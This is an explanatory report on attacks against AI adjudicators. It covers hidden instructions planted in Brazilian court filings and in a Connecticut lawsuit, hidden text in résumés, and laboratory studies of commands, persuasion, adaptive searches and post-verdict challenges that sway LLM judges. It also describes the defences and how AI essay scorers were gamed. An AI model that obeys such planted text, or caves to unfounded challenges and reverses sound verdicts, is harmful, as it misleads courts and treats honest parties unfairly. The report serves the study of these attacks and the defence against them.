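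Checking the model's output catches some of the hidden instructions that get through. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça suggests fixed answer formats, a supporting page reference for each statement and, for tools that only summarise, a block on phrases that only a judge should use, such as an order granting a claim. It concedes that these filters are weak against subtle manipulation, since a hidden instruction can slant a summary that still looks impartial. It therefore recommends adversarial testing with doctored petitions, PDFs and images, and warns that very short tests give a false sense of security.

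### The scan of almost six million filings

Luis Felipe Salomão, now president of the STJ, has announced the results of a new programme against hidden instructions. The court's technical staff scanned almost 6 million filings. The software flagged 116, and human reviewers confirmed hidden instructions in 40, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. The court informed the judges in charge of those cases.

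The precision of the scan was therefore

40 / 116 ≈ 34%,

and the rate of confirmed hidden instructions was

40 / 6,000,000 = 1 in 150,000.

Salomão described the count as the result so far, so reviewers may not have finished with the other 76. If some of those also turn out to be real, both figures will rise. Even if all 116 were real, the rate would be about 1 in 52,000.

The scan made few mistakes, despite its precision of 34%. If all 76 were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about one innocent filing in 79,000. Precision is low because hidden instructions are so rare among the filings, the same base-rate effect as in the earlier example of arbitration wins. The false alarms also did little harm. They took up staff time, but a person checks each flag before the court takes any action against a lawyer, and none of the 76 led to an accusation.

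The scan's recall remains unknown, and reading a random sample of the millions of unflagged filings would reveal little about it. If the scan missed 400 hidden instructions, ten times as many as it confirmed, one unflagged filing in 15,000 would contain one. Staff would then have to read about 45,000 filings for a 95% chance of finding one.

The court has easier ways to learn something about recall. Testers could hide text in copies of old filings, using many concealment methods, and count how many of the copies the scan flags. This would measure recall only for the methods they thought of. The court could also check whether the scan flags the 11 cases that lawyers reported in May, which they had found without the scan. If it missed half of them, its recall would probably be far from complete. If it flagged them all, that would tell the court less, because the lawyers may have found only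 the crudest examples, which software also finds easily.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best comparison. They ran their cheaper detector on 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, collected between 2019 and 2025, and it flagged 2,030, or about 1%. They checked samples by hand and estimated its precision at 86%, which would leave about 1,750 real cases if it holds across all the data. The 1% rate is 1,500 times the STJ's, but the two studies counted different things. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, meant to satisfy software that matches candidates to jobs. The share with an explicit instruction was 9.5% in one of the two datasets and 4.3% in the other, or about 139 résumés in total.

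| | STJ filings | hireEZ résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Documents scanned | almost 6 million | 196,682 |
| Flagged by software | 116 | 2,030 |
| Precision | about 34% | about 86% (estimated from samples) |
| Confirmed or estimated real cases of any kind | 1 in 150,000 | about 1 in 110 |
| Explicit hidden instructions | 1 in 150,000 | about 1 in 1,400 (flagged) |

On a like-for-like basis, explicit instructions were still about a hundred times as common in résumés. Lawyers may be more careful because they sign their filings and can lose their licence, while a rejected applicant loses little. A court file also contains many routine documents in which an instruction would gain nothing. But the detectors could also explain the difference. The cheaper résumé detector wrongly flagged about one innocent document in 560. At that rate, a scan of 6 million filings would produce almost 11,000 false alarms.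 The STJ's scan produced at most 76, so it either scanned cleaner documents or applied much stricter criteria, which usually miss more instructions.

The STJ could probably use a looser scan. If it flagged ten times as many filings and each took five minutes to check, the extra checking would take about 100 hours. The software is cheap. The simpler résumé detector cost about $0.0001 per document, or $600 for 6 million documents. The one that compares pictures with text cost $0.0134 per document, or about $80,000 for the same number. Court filings are often much longer than résumés, so the real cost would be higher.

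The résumé study also shows that a small check of unflagged documents establishes little. Both detectors passed 61,151 of the 62,029 résumés they both processed. The researchers read 100 of these at random and found nothing hidden. At 95% confidence, almost 3% of the unflagged résumés, or about 1,800, could still contain hidden text. The two detectors together found about 720 real cases, so their combined recall could be as low as 29%. The overlap between the detectors suggests that they missed only about 13 cases, but this estimate assumes that they make mistakes independently. Both look for visual concealment and both relied on GPT-5, so they are likely to miss some of the same things.

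Screening designed for explicit commands did badly on the same material. PromptArmor, an existing detector that reads only the text, caught 7% of the manipulated résumés in a test set of 10,000. DataSentinel, another text-only detector, caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. A hidden list of skills reads like any other, so a detector needs an image of the page to spot it. The study did not measure whether any of the hidden text changed a hiring decision.

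### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The Connecticut case shows that a person can sometimes find hidden text without software. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, was suing over access to health care records. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reviewing the docket on paper. In the electronic file, that space contained tiny white type directing any AI that read the filing to agree with the plaintiff and to treat an earlier ruling by a clerk as an error that needed correcting.

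Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain, and specifically warned against concealing text. The plaintiff then hid text again, and once more on the morning of the hearing, when it included a joke addressed to the reader and a hidden link to a video. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision of 6 August 2026 at length, including the plaintiff's defence. The plaintiff claimed to have been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. Some earlier orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and the plaintiff claimed to have wanted to find out whether anyone was reading the filings. The plaintiff also said that the hidden text appeared in a second filing because of a copying mistake, and that the later messages were a joke.

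Spader did not believe this. He called it "stunning" that the plaintiff kept hiding messages after receiving notice of the hearing. Anyone who wanted to raise the possible use of AI could have done so in visible text that the other side could answer, so he took the hiding as evidence of bad purpose.

The instruction asked for a favourable result, which also counts against the claim that it was an audit. To learn whether software was reading the filings, the plaintiff could have asked for a harmless, recognisable mark in the reply, as conference organisers have done to catch reviewers who use AI. The underlying complaint is more reasonable, since a litigant cannot tell from a one-word order whether a person, a program or nobody considered the argument, but a sentence of reasons from the court would address that better than a hidden test.

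The instruction had no effect on any ruling. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review or decide filings, and Spader had denied the underlying motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's summary of the decision. He still held that "the wrong lies in the attempt". The text was aimed at any tool a reader might use, including the other side's, and he reasoned that a concealed falsehood is improper even if its target never reads it. A rule that punished only successful attempts would also be hard to apply, because a court would have to show how its software would have answered without the hidden text.

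Spader compared the hidden instruction to an *ex parte* communication, a private message to the judge that the other side does not see. Courts forbid these because each side must be able to answer what the other tells the judge. The comparison fits well here, since the defendant could not rebut a passage it could not see. The hidden instruction is worse in one respect, because a judge who receives a private letter knows about it and can disclose it, but may never learn of a hidden instruction when relying on an AI summary.

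No existing rule specifically addressed this conduct. Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court filings, but it requires people to verify AI output, and Spader pointed out that it doesn't cover someone who corrupts the material an AI reads. He relied instead on the duty of candour and the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. He found no American decision on the point, so he cited the Parauapebas ruling, which he had read in a translation made with Google's Gemini.

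As a sanction, Spader withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. The plaintiff must now file on paper, but can continue the case and still use AI to help write the documents. Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. White type does not show on paper, so the clerk and any AI that later works from a scan receive only what a human reader can see.

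### What sanctions add to screening

If a court only screens filings, a lawyer could hide an instruction in every one, lose nothing when the software removes it, and benefit whenever it gets through. A sanction gives the lawyer something to lose, though a low chance of detection weakens the deterrent, as with Forethought's small fines.

In a hypothetical case based on the figures from Parauapebas, a lawyer receives 30% of whatever the client wins, and courts detect one hidden instruction in ten. Detection cancels any benefit and brings a fine of 10% of the claim. The lawyer then profits on average only if the instruction raises the chance of winning by more than about 4 percentage points. If courts detect half of all attempts, the threshold rises to 33 points. A fixed fine of R$3,242, the amount in the first Supreme Federal Court case, would deter far less in a claim as large as the one in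 Parauapebas. If courts detected one attempt in ten, the lawyer would profit on average from an instruction that raised the chance of winning by a fifth of a percentage point. For most lawyers, referral to the bar is probably a greater threat than the fine, because a 30-day suspension can cost them more.

It is unclear whether the sanctions have deterred anyone. Courts kept finding hidden instructions after the publicity in May, but they were also looking harder, and some of the filings may have predated it. The Connecticut plaintiff continued after a direct warning. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of manipulated résumés in one dataset fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in late 2025. They suspect that applicants had become more afraid of detection, but have no direct evidence of the reason. The STJ could run a better test by sorting the 40 filings it has already confirmed by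 date and comparing the rates before and after the Parauapebas fine, although with so few cases it could detect only a large change.

Sanctions also help protect people whom a court's screening does not. Removing hidden text from the court's copy of a filing does not protect an opposing lawyer whose own AI reads the original file. The threat of a fine helps protect that lawyer too by discouraging hidden text, and a note in the case file at least provides a warning.

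It can be hard to decide who is to blame for a hidden command. A technical note by CIJMG (2026), a unit of the Minas Gerais courts, treats hidden commands as deliberate by nature, unlike invented citations, which may result from carelessness. Whoever wrote the command acted deliberately, but someone else may have filed the document. Moraes fined a lawyer who blamed a colleague. A Tarde reported that one of the two lawyers in Parauapebas said she was a former partner of the other, worked in different areas of law and had no access to the case file before the ruling. Estado de Minas warns that people can unknowingly file hidden commands when they use downloaded templates or other people's drafts.

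Holding the signatory responsible regardless gives lawyers a strong reason to check their documents, which takes seconds. This rule is harder on people without lawyers, who may never have heard of the risk. A court can reduce the risk of punishing the wrong person by asking for the document's editing history and earlier drafts, and by hearing the signatory before imposing a sanction, as Spader did. His sanction, a requirement to file on paper, also does much less harm to an innocent person than a fine or a suspension.

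## Language-model judges attacked in the laboratory

Brazil's courts have found hidden instructions in filings, but they have not published how often these would have changed a ruling. Laboratory researchers can measure this effect because they choose cases with known right answers and can test the model on each one many times. Their cases are mostly exam questions, translations and chatbot answers rather than disputes, and many of the models they tested are now old. The experiments are still useful for comparing attacks and identifying the drawbacks of defences.

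### How to measure an attack

A researcher starts with a fixed set of submissions of known merit, such as mathematical solutions that each contain a deliberate error. The judge first rules on each unaltered submission, which gives the clean verdict. The researcher then alters each submission without changing its merit, for example by adding flattery, and has the judge rule again. Comparing the two verdicts across the set gives the attack success rate.

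Suppose that 100 claims all deserve to fail, and that the judge wrongly grants 10 of them in a clean run. After the researcher adds a persuasive passage to each, it grants 32. The success rate is not 32%, because the judge also grants bad claims without the passage:

32% − 10% = 22 percentage points.

Another method is to count only the 90 claims that the judge rejected in the clean run. With the passage, it grants 25 of these, or about 28%. That is also too high, because a judge can rule differently on an identical file. If it grants 5 of the 90 in a second clean run, the passage accounts for only

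(25 − 5) / 90 ≈ 22%.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions, makes this correction case by case, counting an attack as successful only if the same deviation does not occur in an attack-free run. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports the attack-free rate separately. In its paper-reviewing task, one model produced the attacker's desired outcome 3% of the time with no attack and 100% of the time under each of the simple attacks. The correction hardly matters for a gap that wide, but it can remove most of an effect of a few percentage points.

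Making sure that the altered submission has the same merit is harder. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had two strong models compare each rewritten answer with the original, and kept only the rewrites that both models rated as unchanged in substance. For most kinds of rewriting, 83 to 100% passed. Only 6% passed when the rewrite added a quotation from an authority, so little can be concluded from the results for that kind.

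The format of the judgment also matters. Al Masoud and colleagues distinguish between scoring one submission, comparing two and ranking several. Researchers who use comparisons usually run each pair in both orders, because some judges favour a submission for its position. Subramanian found that, on one difficult test, swapping the order changed 29% of verdicts by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small 2026 model, but less than 3% of verdicts by larger models that reasoned before answering.

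### Commands, tricks and automated searches

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest assessment in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, testing 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 models. They first released the paper in June 2025 and later added GPT-5 to the tests. For tasks such as translation, summarising, coding and mathematics, they paired a good reference answer with a deliberately poor one, then used the attacks to try to make the judge favour the poor one. Eight of the attacks are fixed recipes, most of which add a command, a fake exchange or fake reasoning. The other seven are automated searches that try many versions and keep the most successful.

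The most successful attack combined several tricks. On translations, it succeeded in 94.6% of cases when the judge scored the poor answer alone, and in 51.1% when the judge compared that answer with the good one. Both figures can include cases in which the attack did not change the judge's decision. For single scores, Li and colleagues count a success whenever the score is higher than the change in the answer's measured quality would justify. Added text can lower the measured quality, so an attack can count as successful even if the score stays the same. For comparisons, they count every case in which the judge prefers the poor answer, even if it would have done so without the attack. An attack on a judge that chose at random would therefore count as successful in about 50% of cases.

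The size of the score inflation is often more informative than the success rate. Across seven attacks, the average success rate for GPT-5 was 82.8%, but the average inflation was equivalent to only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. Inflation of that size would matter to a student just below the pass mark but not to one far from it.

Judges were easier to fool on open-ended work. In comparisons, the average success rate of attacks was 74% for summaries of code and 70% for summaries of text, but only about 30% for mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that superficial tricks are harder to tell from real quality where the criteria are partly subjective. If this holds for disputes, an attack should affect a finding on whether a delay was reasonable more than a finding on whether a builder received a payment.

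They also attacked a commercial product, Alibaba's PAI-Judge. The simple attacks barely changed its scores, and an automated search did not produce a stable increase. Adding long, irrelevant text to the result of the search raised the score of a flawed answer to about 8 out of 10 at the greatest length tested. At some other lengths, the overall score from a second version of the product fell to about 1. This was a single example, but it illustrates why practising in private helps an attacker, since a party with only one attempt could easily have picked a length that lowered its score.

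In a doctoral thesis from October, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) compares four attacks. The first is a direct command. The next two work mainly through the surrounding content, one by overloading the judge with rare words and the other by building a misleading context. The fourth rewords the most successful variants of a text over 20 generations, using up to 1,000 queries to the judge. An attack succeeds if it moves the score by at least two points or changes the winner of a comparison. Each figure below comes from 200 attempts and has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points.

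| Judge | Direct command | Rare words | Misleading context | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Against four of the five judges, the search beat the misleading context by only 4 to 7 points, close to the margin of error, and against Llama the direct command did slightly better than the search. An operator should therefore worry about parties with one good template as well as those willing to run 1,000 queries. Keeping the model's identity secret would give limited protection, because attacks built on one open model worked against another in 50 to 63% of attempts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest judges in the thesis, date from 2023 and 2024.

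### Persuasion without commands

Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of persuasive wording that gives the judge no orders. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics tests, had GPT-4o write solutions containing errors, and had people check the solutions. Language-model judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven kinds of persuasive appeal.

The most reliable persuasion technique was an appeal to reciprocity, in which the writer mentions the effort put into the solution and trusts the judge to reflect it in the score. It raised the average score in 23 of the 24 combinations of four judges and six tests. Appeals to consistency with the judge's earlier rulings worked in 22, and had the largest effect where they worked. Pleas for pity worked in only 7. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four judges, gave lower average scores on every test when the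 writer claimed that most people agreed with the solution, so a party who chooses the wrong appeal can lower its own score.

The effects were small in absolute terms. The largest average gain, 8%, raised GPT-3.5's score on one test from 3.88 to 4.19. A bigger problem was that these judges often gave wrong solutions more than 3 out of 5 even without an appeal. Combining two appeals raised one judge's scores by up to 10.6%. When that judge compared two solutions, an appeal to consistency raised a solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, almost entirely by turning ties into wins.

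*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CoC-Seduce, a benchmark based on a game that, unlike mathematics, has procedural rules an advocate can try to argue around. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a player describes an action, and the game master decides whether it succeeds automatically or needs a dice roll. A risky action needs a roll however well the player describes it. Claims handlers make a similar decision when they choose whether to pay at once or ask for more proof.

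Three language models wrote the benchmark's 5,376 player statements, and experienced players checked them. Each action has four wordings. One is neutral, one claims expertise, one leaves out the risk, and one uses what Chen and colleagues call pseudo-logic, a plausible but irrelevant reason why the action must succeed. They gave 22 models, the newest from June 2026, each statement with a true account of the situation, and told the models to rule by that account.

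On average, the models wrongly waived the roll in 3.6% of neutral cases and 17.1% of cases with pseudo-logic, an increase of 13.4 percentage points. Claimed expertise added 6.0 points and leaving out the risk added 3.2. The models already had the facts, so more evidence would not have prevented these mistakes. Nearly all their errors favoured the player, since they waived a required roll in 9.3% of cases but demanded an unnecessary one in less than 0.1%. An insurer with such an adjudicator would get few complaints from honest claimants and might not notice the claims it wrongly paid.

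Results varied widely between models. Pseudo-logic raised the error rate by 35 points for GPT-5.4, 17 for GPT-5.5 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. Newer versions were not always better, and the two models built for extended reasoning did worse than most, so an operator has to repeat the test after every change of model.

Which model wrote the attacks mattered just as much. Judges failed on 17% of the statements written by Gemini 3.5 Flash but on only 2% of those written by GPT-5.4. Part of this gap comes from the scenarios, since Gemini's were harder even when worded neutrally. A tester who had used only GPT-5.4 to write the attacks would still have concluded that most of these judges were safe.

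### Newer models

Subramanian tested four judges from late 2026 on pairs of answers to standard questions, with a note to the evaluator added to the worse answer. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 each reversed 2.3% of their correct verdicts when the note was present, though GPT-5.6 reversed 1.1% when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 5.5 reversed 0.4%, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that runs on a laptop, reversed 77.3%. Haiku's overall accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, apparently because it treated the note as evidence against the answer. Treating notes this way improves security but penalises an honest party who unknowingly files a document with hidden text.

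These rates differ greatly from the 82.8% for GPT-5, but the two studies define success differently. Li and colleagues count small inflations of a score as successes, while Subramanian counts only correct verdicts that become wrong. Subramanian also told every judge to ignore claims about grading.

A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness. Subramanian also tested 14 cheap "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text. One of them, Mercury-Decide, was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but the note reversed 49% of its correct verdicts. The note reversed none of the correct verdicts from another decision model, DReX-Max.

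Resistance to commands also does not guarantee resistance to other attacks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in source documents that models used to write compliance documents, a different task from judging. Claude Sonnet 5 never obeyed an instruction to override its orders, but attacks of all kinds succeeded against it 10.7% of the time on average, so some other kinds must have worked much more often. The average was 55.8% for GPT-4o and above 83% for each of the three small open models.

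The newest judges also remain sensitive to presentation. In Subramanian's tests, fake citations changed about 30% of every language-model judge's verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of verdicts, and an audit of the rewrites confirmed that the substance was unchanged. A party can't rewrite its opponent's brief, so the effect of tone is more a source of unfairness than an exploit. It would harm a distressed claimant who writes without a lawyer.

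None of these attacks targeted a real dispute with evidence and arguments from both sides. Real case files are longer, an opponent can point out a fake citation, and a human may review the result. The experiment by Suttle and Lillis used real legal questions but no attacks. An operator can use the laboratory results to decide what to test, but has to measure the rates on its own cases.

### Objecting after the verdict

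Most experiments end when the judge rules, but in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (June 2026) continued the conversation. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, to compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers and then to reconsider their verdicts.

The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when they received the same request again, and none when they received a neutral request to reconsider. The researchers then sent challenges that favoured the losing answer and either expressed doubt, claimed that outside experts disagreed, or gave reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge claimed expert authority.

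In a second version, the researchers chose which answer each challenge would support without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the winner. The judges reversed 19.4% of verdicts overall and 31.7% after a claim of authority, but they did not favour the supported answer more often than before. The published figures imply that slightly more than half of the reversals went against the supported answer.

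By the same figures, challenges for the losing answer reversed about 18% of verdicts in the second version, compared with 49% in the first. The reason for this gap is unclear. An operator should not assume that either rate will hold in its own system.

Some reversals corrected mistakes. In the first version, the judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with human preferences, but also 45% of those that agreed with them. They were therefore hardly better than chance at telling a justified objection from an unjustified one. Since about 68 in 100 original verdicts agreed with the human preference, the objections would spoil about 31 good verdicts and repair about 17 bad ones:

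68 − (0.45 × 68) + (0.54 × 32) ≈ 55.

Agreement with people would fall from 68% to about 55%. The judges' stated confidence was always at least 70 out of 100 before the challenge, so it gave no warning. Their new reasons had little in common with the old ones, which suggests that the judges were justifying the new verdict afterwards rather than correcting a specific error. Verdicts were reversed most often, 75% of the time, in cases where the two judges had initially disagreed.

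In a series of challenges, the share of verdicts that differed from the original was 10% after an expression of doubt, rose to 39% after a claim of authority, and fell to 19% after an argument from evidence. A party who could choose when to stop would stop once the verdict had been reversed.

This matters for appeals because usually only the loser objects. Suppose a company wins half of its cases and challenges every loss, while its opponents challenge none of theirs. If 18% of the challenges succeed, the company wins 59% of its cases overall, and if 49% succeed, it wins about 75%. A company with a standard objection could do this at almost no cost. The cheap automated reconsideration that Forethought proposes for losing parties would be vulnerable to this unless the second review is independent of the first.

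The simplest protection is to send the appeal to a fresh judge that sees neither the first verdict nor the conversation, and to let the other side answer the objection. Dutta and Moharir also suggest requiring the judge to identify a substantive error before it changes a verdict. Claims of authority need their own rule, for example that an expert's opinion counts only if the expert's report is in the file. The operator could test the appeal procedure by submitting empty objections to sound rulings, which should be rejected, and justified objections to rulings with a planted error, which should be accepted.

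The same concern applies when parties comment on a draft. The American Arbitration Association doesn't show its draft awards to the parties, which closes the route that Dutta and Moharir tested but also prevents a party from pointing out a real error of reasoning. The parties' comments on the AI's summaries may carry a similar risk, because a party could use them to persuade the model to drop an accurate but unwelcome reading of a document. The system should therefore check each requested change against the document.

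### What the defences gain and cost

Li and colleagues tested defences on translations, where attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time without protection. They also measured what share of harmless submissions the filters wrongly blocked, and how well the other defences preserved the judge's scores on harmless submissions.

| Defence | Attack success | Effect on harmless submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | blocks 57% |
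| The same filter, applied passage by passage | 21.7% | blocks 60% |
| Language model asked to spot attacks | 27.3% | blocks 33% |
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | preserves 30% of clean scoring |
| Markers around the submission | 61.1% | preserves 93% |
| Repeating the instructions after the submission | 63.8% | preserves 92% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.8% | preserves 93% |

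One input filter flags improbable text using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected each word is to a language model. It can catch strings of odd characters, but it can also flag honest text that is unusual. The filter using a language model as the detector had the best balance between catching attacks and accepting harmless submissions, but it still blocked a third of the harmless ones, with large differences between language pairs.

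Such a filter would be unusable as an automatic gate. It stopped about 54% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose that 100 submissions in 10,000 contain such an attack. The filter would stop 54 of them and block 3,300 honest submissions, so its precision would be

54 / (54 + 3,300) ≈ 1.6%.

The résumé detector that looks for concealed type had far fewer false alarms, because concealment is easier to recognise than manipulative content.

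Maloyan tested lighter filters against the adaptive search, which succeeded 73.8% of the time against the weakest judge. Checking for improbable text reduced this to 58.4%, filtering instructions to 63.7%, and content moderation to 67.5%. All three together reduced it to 42.1%, which is still more than half the original rate.

**Rewritten prompts.** Adding markers, reminders and warnings to the prompt had no measurable effect in the test by Li and colleagues. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, warnings helped only partly, and asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse. The 2026 judges did well, but all of them were instructed to ignore claims about grading, so the result does not show how much the instruction contributed.

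Replacing the whole prompt can have a much larger effect, in either direction. One attack made the small model Mistral-7B prefer the worse translation 37.5% of the time with one widely used prompt and 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues then improved the second prompt piece by piece and reduced the rate to 14.2%. But for OpenChat, the model they had tuned the prompt on, the average rate over three attacks rose from 2.1% to 6.1%. An operator can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

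Splitting the judgment into narrow questions is more promising. Subramanian used a checklist that asks, for example, whether the final answer is correct and whether the response is complete. With the checklist, the success rate of the note to the evaluator fell from 36% to 16% for one medium-sized decision model. Writing the checklists cost about $0.16 per 1,000 cases. But for DReX-Max, on which the note had never worked, the checklist raised the success rate of a different attack from 5% to 22%.

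A committee puts the same submission to several models and takes the majority verdict. In Maloyan's test, the adaptive search succeeded against 39.4% of verdicts with three models from different families, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven. The rate for the best single model, Claude 3 Opus, was 42.9%, so a committee of three offers little improvement, but a committee of seven cuts the rate by more than half. Maloyan compares the committees with the weakest single judge, Gemma-3-4B, which had a rate of 73.8%, but an operator would normally use a stronger model.

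If the seven members made mistakes independently, the attack would have to fool each of them about 35% of the time to win 19.3% of the votes. That is lower than the rate for any single judge under an attack built for it, which suggests that attacks built for one model often failed on the others. Maloyan offers the same explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, the committee would give less protection against an attacker who could practise on all its members. In preliminary tests, committees of models from the same family also gave much less protection, because such models tend to make the same mistakes.

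A committee of seven needs about seven times as much computing as a single model, though Maloyan estimates that it responds only about 8% more slowly if the models run at the same time. The estimated loss of ordinary quality is about 2%. Split votes also serve as a warning, and Maloyan's procedure sends them to a human. Honest but difficult cases will split the vote too, so the operator has to plan for reviewing them. A committee can't correct a bias that all its members share, such as the sensitivity to fake citations.

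**Adversarial training.** The developer adds attacked submissions, labelled with the correct verdict, to the training data so that the model learns to ignore the attack. None of these experiments measured how much this helps a judge. Maloyan reviews the method and lists three drawbacks. Generating attacks at every training step multiplies the cost of training, accuracy on clean submissions can fall, and a model trained against one kind of attack can remain vulnerable to others. Training a model specially for judging is not a substitute for adversarial training. In tests by Li and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 75.5% against models trained this way and 75.6% against general-purpose models.

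Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defence they face, so the gains in the table are probably the most these defences would achieve against a determined party. Researchers have studied such attackers more closely in the game of Go. An AI model in training can find weaknesses in its grader without any human planning the attack, and it may get far more attempts than the 1,000 in Maloyan's search.

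## Essay-scoring software and the experts invited to fool it

Long before language models existed, testing companies had to deal with people who knew how the grader worked. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admission test for American graduate schools, developed essay-scoring software called e-rater. ETS first used it in 1999 on a business-school admission test, then invited people to fool it and published the results before extending it to GRE essays in 2008. Few other adjudicators have such a long public record of attacks and repairs.

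### How e-rater turned a text into a score

E-rater did not read an essay for its meaning. It measured features of the text that tend to accompany good writing, and combined them in a weighted sum:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a measured feature and each b is a fixed number. ETS set these numbers by regression, using essays that people had already scored to calculate the values that brought the software's scores closest to theirs. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, describes a version with 11 features. Nine measured aspects of writing quality, such as grammar and organisation. The other two compared the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question, but ETS left them out when scoring the GRE because they barely improved the match with human scores.

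Some of e-rater's measurements were crude. Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT and a prominent critic of the software, explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) that it assessed organisation and development by the number of sections in an essay and their average length. It assessed vocabulary partly by how long and how rare the words were. Good writers tend to score well on such measures, but bad writers can learn to do so too. Perelman compares the measures to a wall of books in a house, which suggests that the owner is well read but may have been bought by a decorator.

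### The invited attack of 2001

For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 people, including linguistics professors, students and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They told the participants how e-rater worked in general, which techniques it used and which cue words it looked for. They asked each participant to answer two GRE questions twice, once to get a higher score than the essay deserved and once to get a lower one. The participants wrote 63 essays, which two trained readers also scored on the GRE's six-point scale without knowing what each writer intended.

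E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays that the writers expected it to overrate, 20 of them by a point or more. Its score exceeded the readers' average by at least three points for three essays, two to three points for five, and one to one and a half points for 12. It overrated the other six by only half a point, which means little because the two readers gave different scores to almost half of all the essays. Attempts to get an undeservedly low score succeeded in only 10 of 24 cases.

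In a companion study by the same team, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote essays in the ordinary way, and e-rater came within one point of the human readers on 93% of them. It did so on only about 65% of the attack essays. Agreement between human readers fell much less, from 99% to 92%.

The largest gains came from writing a few paragraphs and repeating them several times. Rewording the first sentence of each copy and reordering the rest also worked. Other writers fooled e-rater with rambling or illogical essays that contained relevant words and complex sentences. These attackers knew far more than a typical student, so the study can't be used to estimate how often students would cheat. But repeating a paragraph takes no expertise, and the study let ETS find that weakness without waiting for a student to try it.

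### BABEL

According to Perelman's web page *BABEL Generator*, supporters of essay-scoring software argued that expert writers could fool it but students could not. In response, Perelman and three undergraduates built a program less intelligent than any student, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), in 2014. They met once a week and finished it in four weeks. The program takes up to three keywords and produces long, mostly well-formed sentences full of rare words that make no sense together.

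They paid to use a practice website for the GRE on which e-rater alone scored the essays. It gave all 38 of BABEL's scored essays at least 4 out of 6, and 16 of them the top score. Perelman published the length of each essay, which shows how much length mattered:

| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 950 words | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
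| Over 950 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The website refused to score one more essay because, at 1,071 words, it was too long. No warning concerned the lack of meaning.

Students can't use BABEL in an examination, but Perelman argues that they can learn its tactics by memorising rare words and padding their sentences. In an ETS experiment from the same year, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90% of the scores did not change, which suggests that adding a few rare words has little effect. Padding is probably the greater risk, since it needs no special vocabulary.

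ETS also found possible signs of coaching in its own results. On one type of GRE essay, e-rater gave test takers from mainland China scores more than half a point higher on average than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there taught students to memorise long passages, which the software would reward but a person might recognise as irrelevant. They did not find the same gap in Taiwan, so the writers' first language alone can't explain it. But later ETS research pointed to e-rater's lenient scoring of grammar and the extra credit it gave long essays, which would also raise the scores of students without such coaching. The comparison therefore identified a group of essays worth reading closely but could not show that any particular student had gamed the test.

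### From exploits to warnings

ETS responded to these weaknesses by adding warnings, which it calls advisories. Some flag essays that share little vocabulary with the question, and others flag repeated words. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), summarising their earlier study, report that later versions of e-rater flag essays with repeated paragraphs and send them to human readers without a machine score. In *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) found that some advisories were more consistent than others at identifying responses that software and people would score differently.

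None of the existing warnings caught BABEL's essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) confirmed this for ETS in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They used BABEL to generate more than 100,000 essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 without warning. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores that were still much too high.

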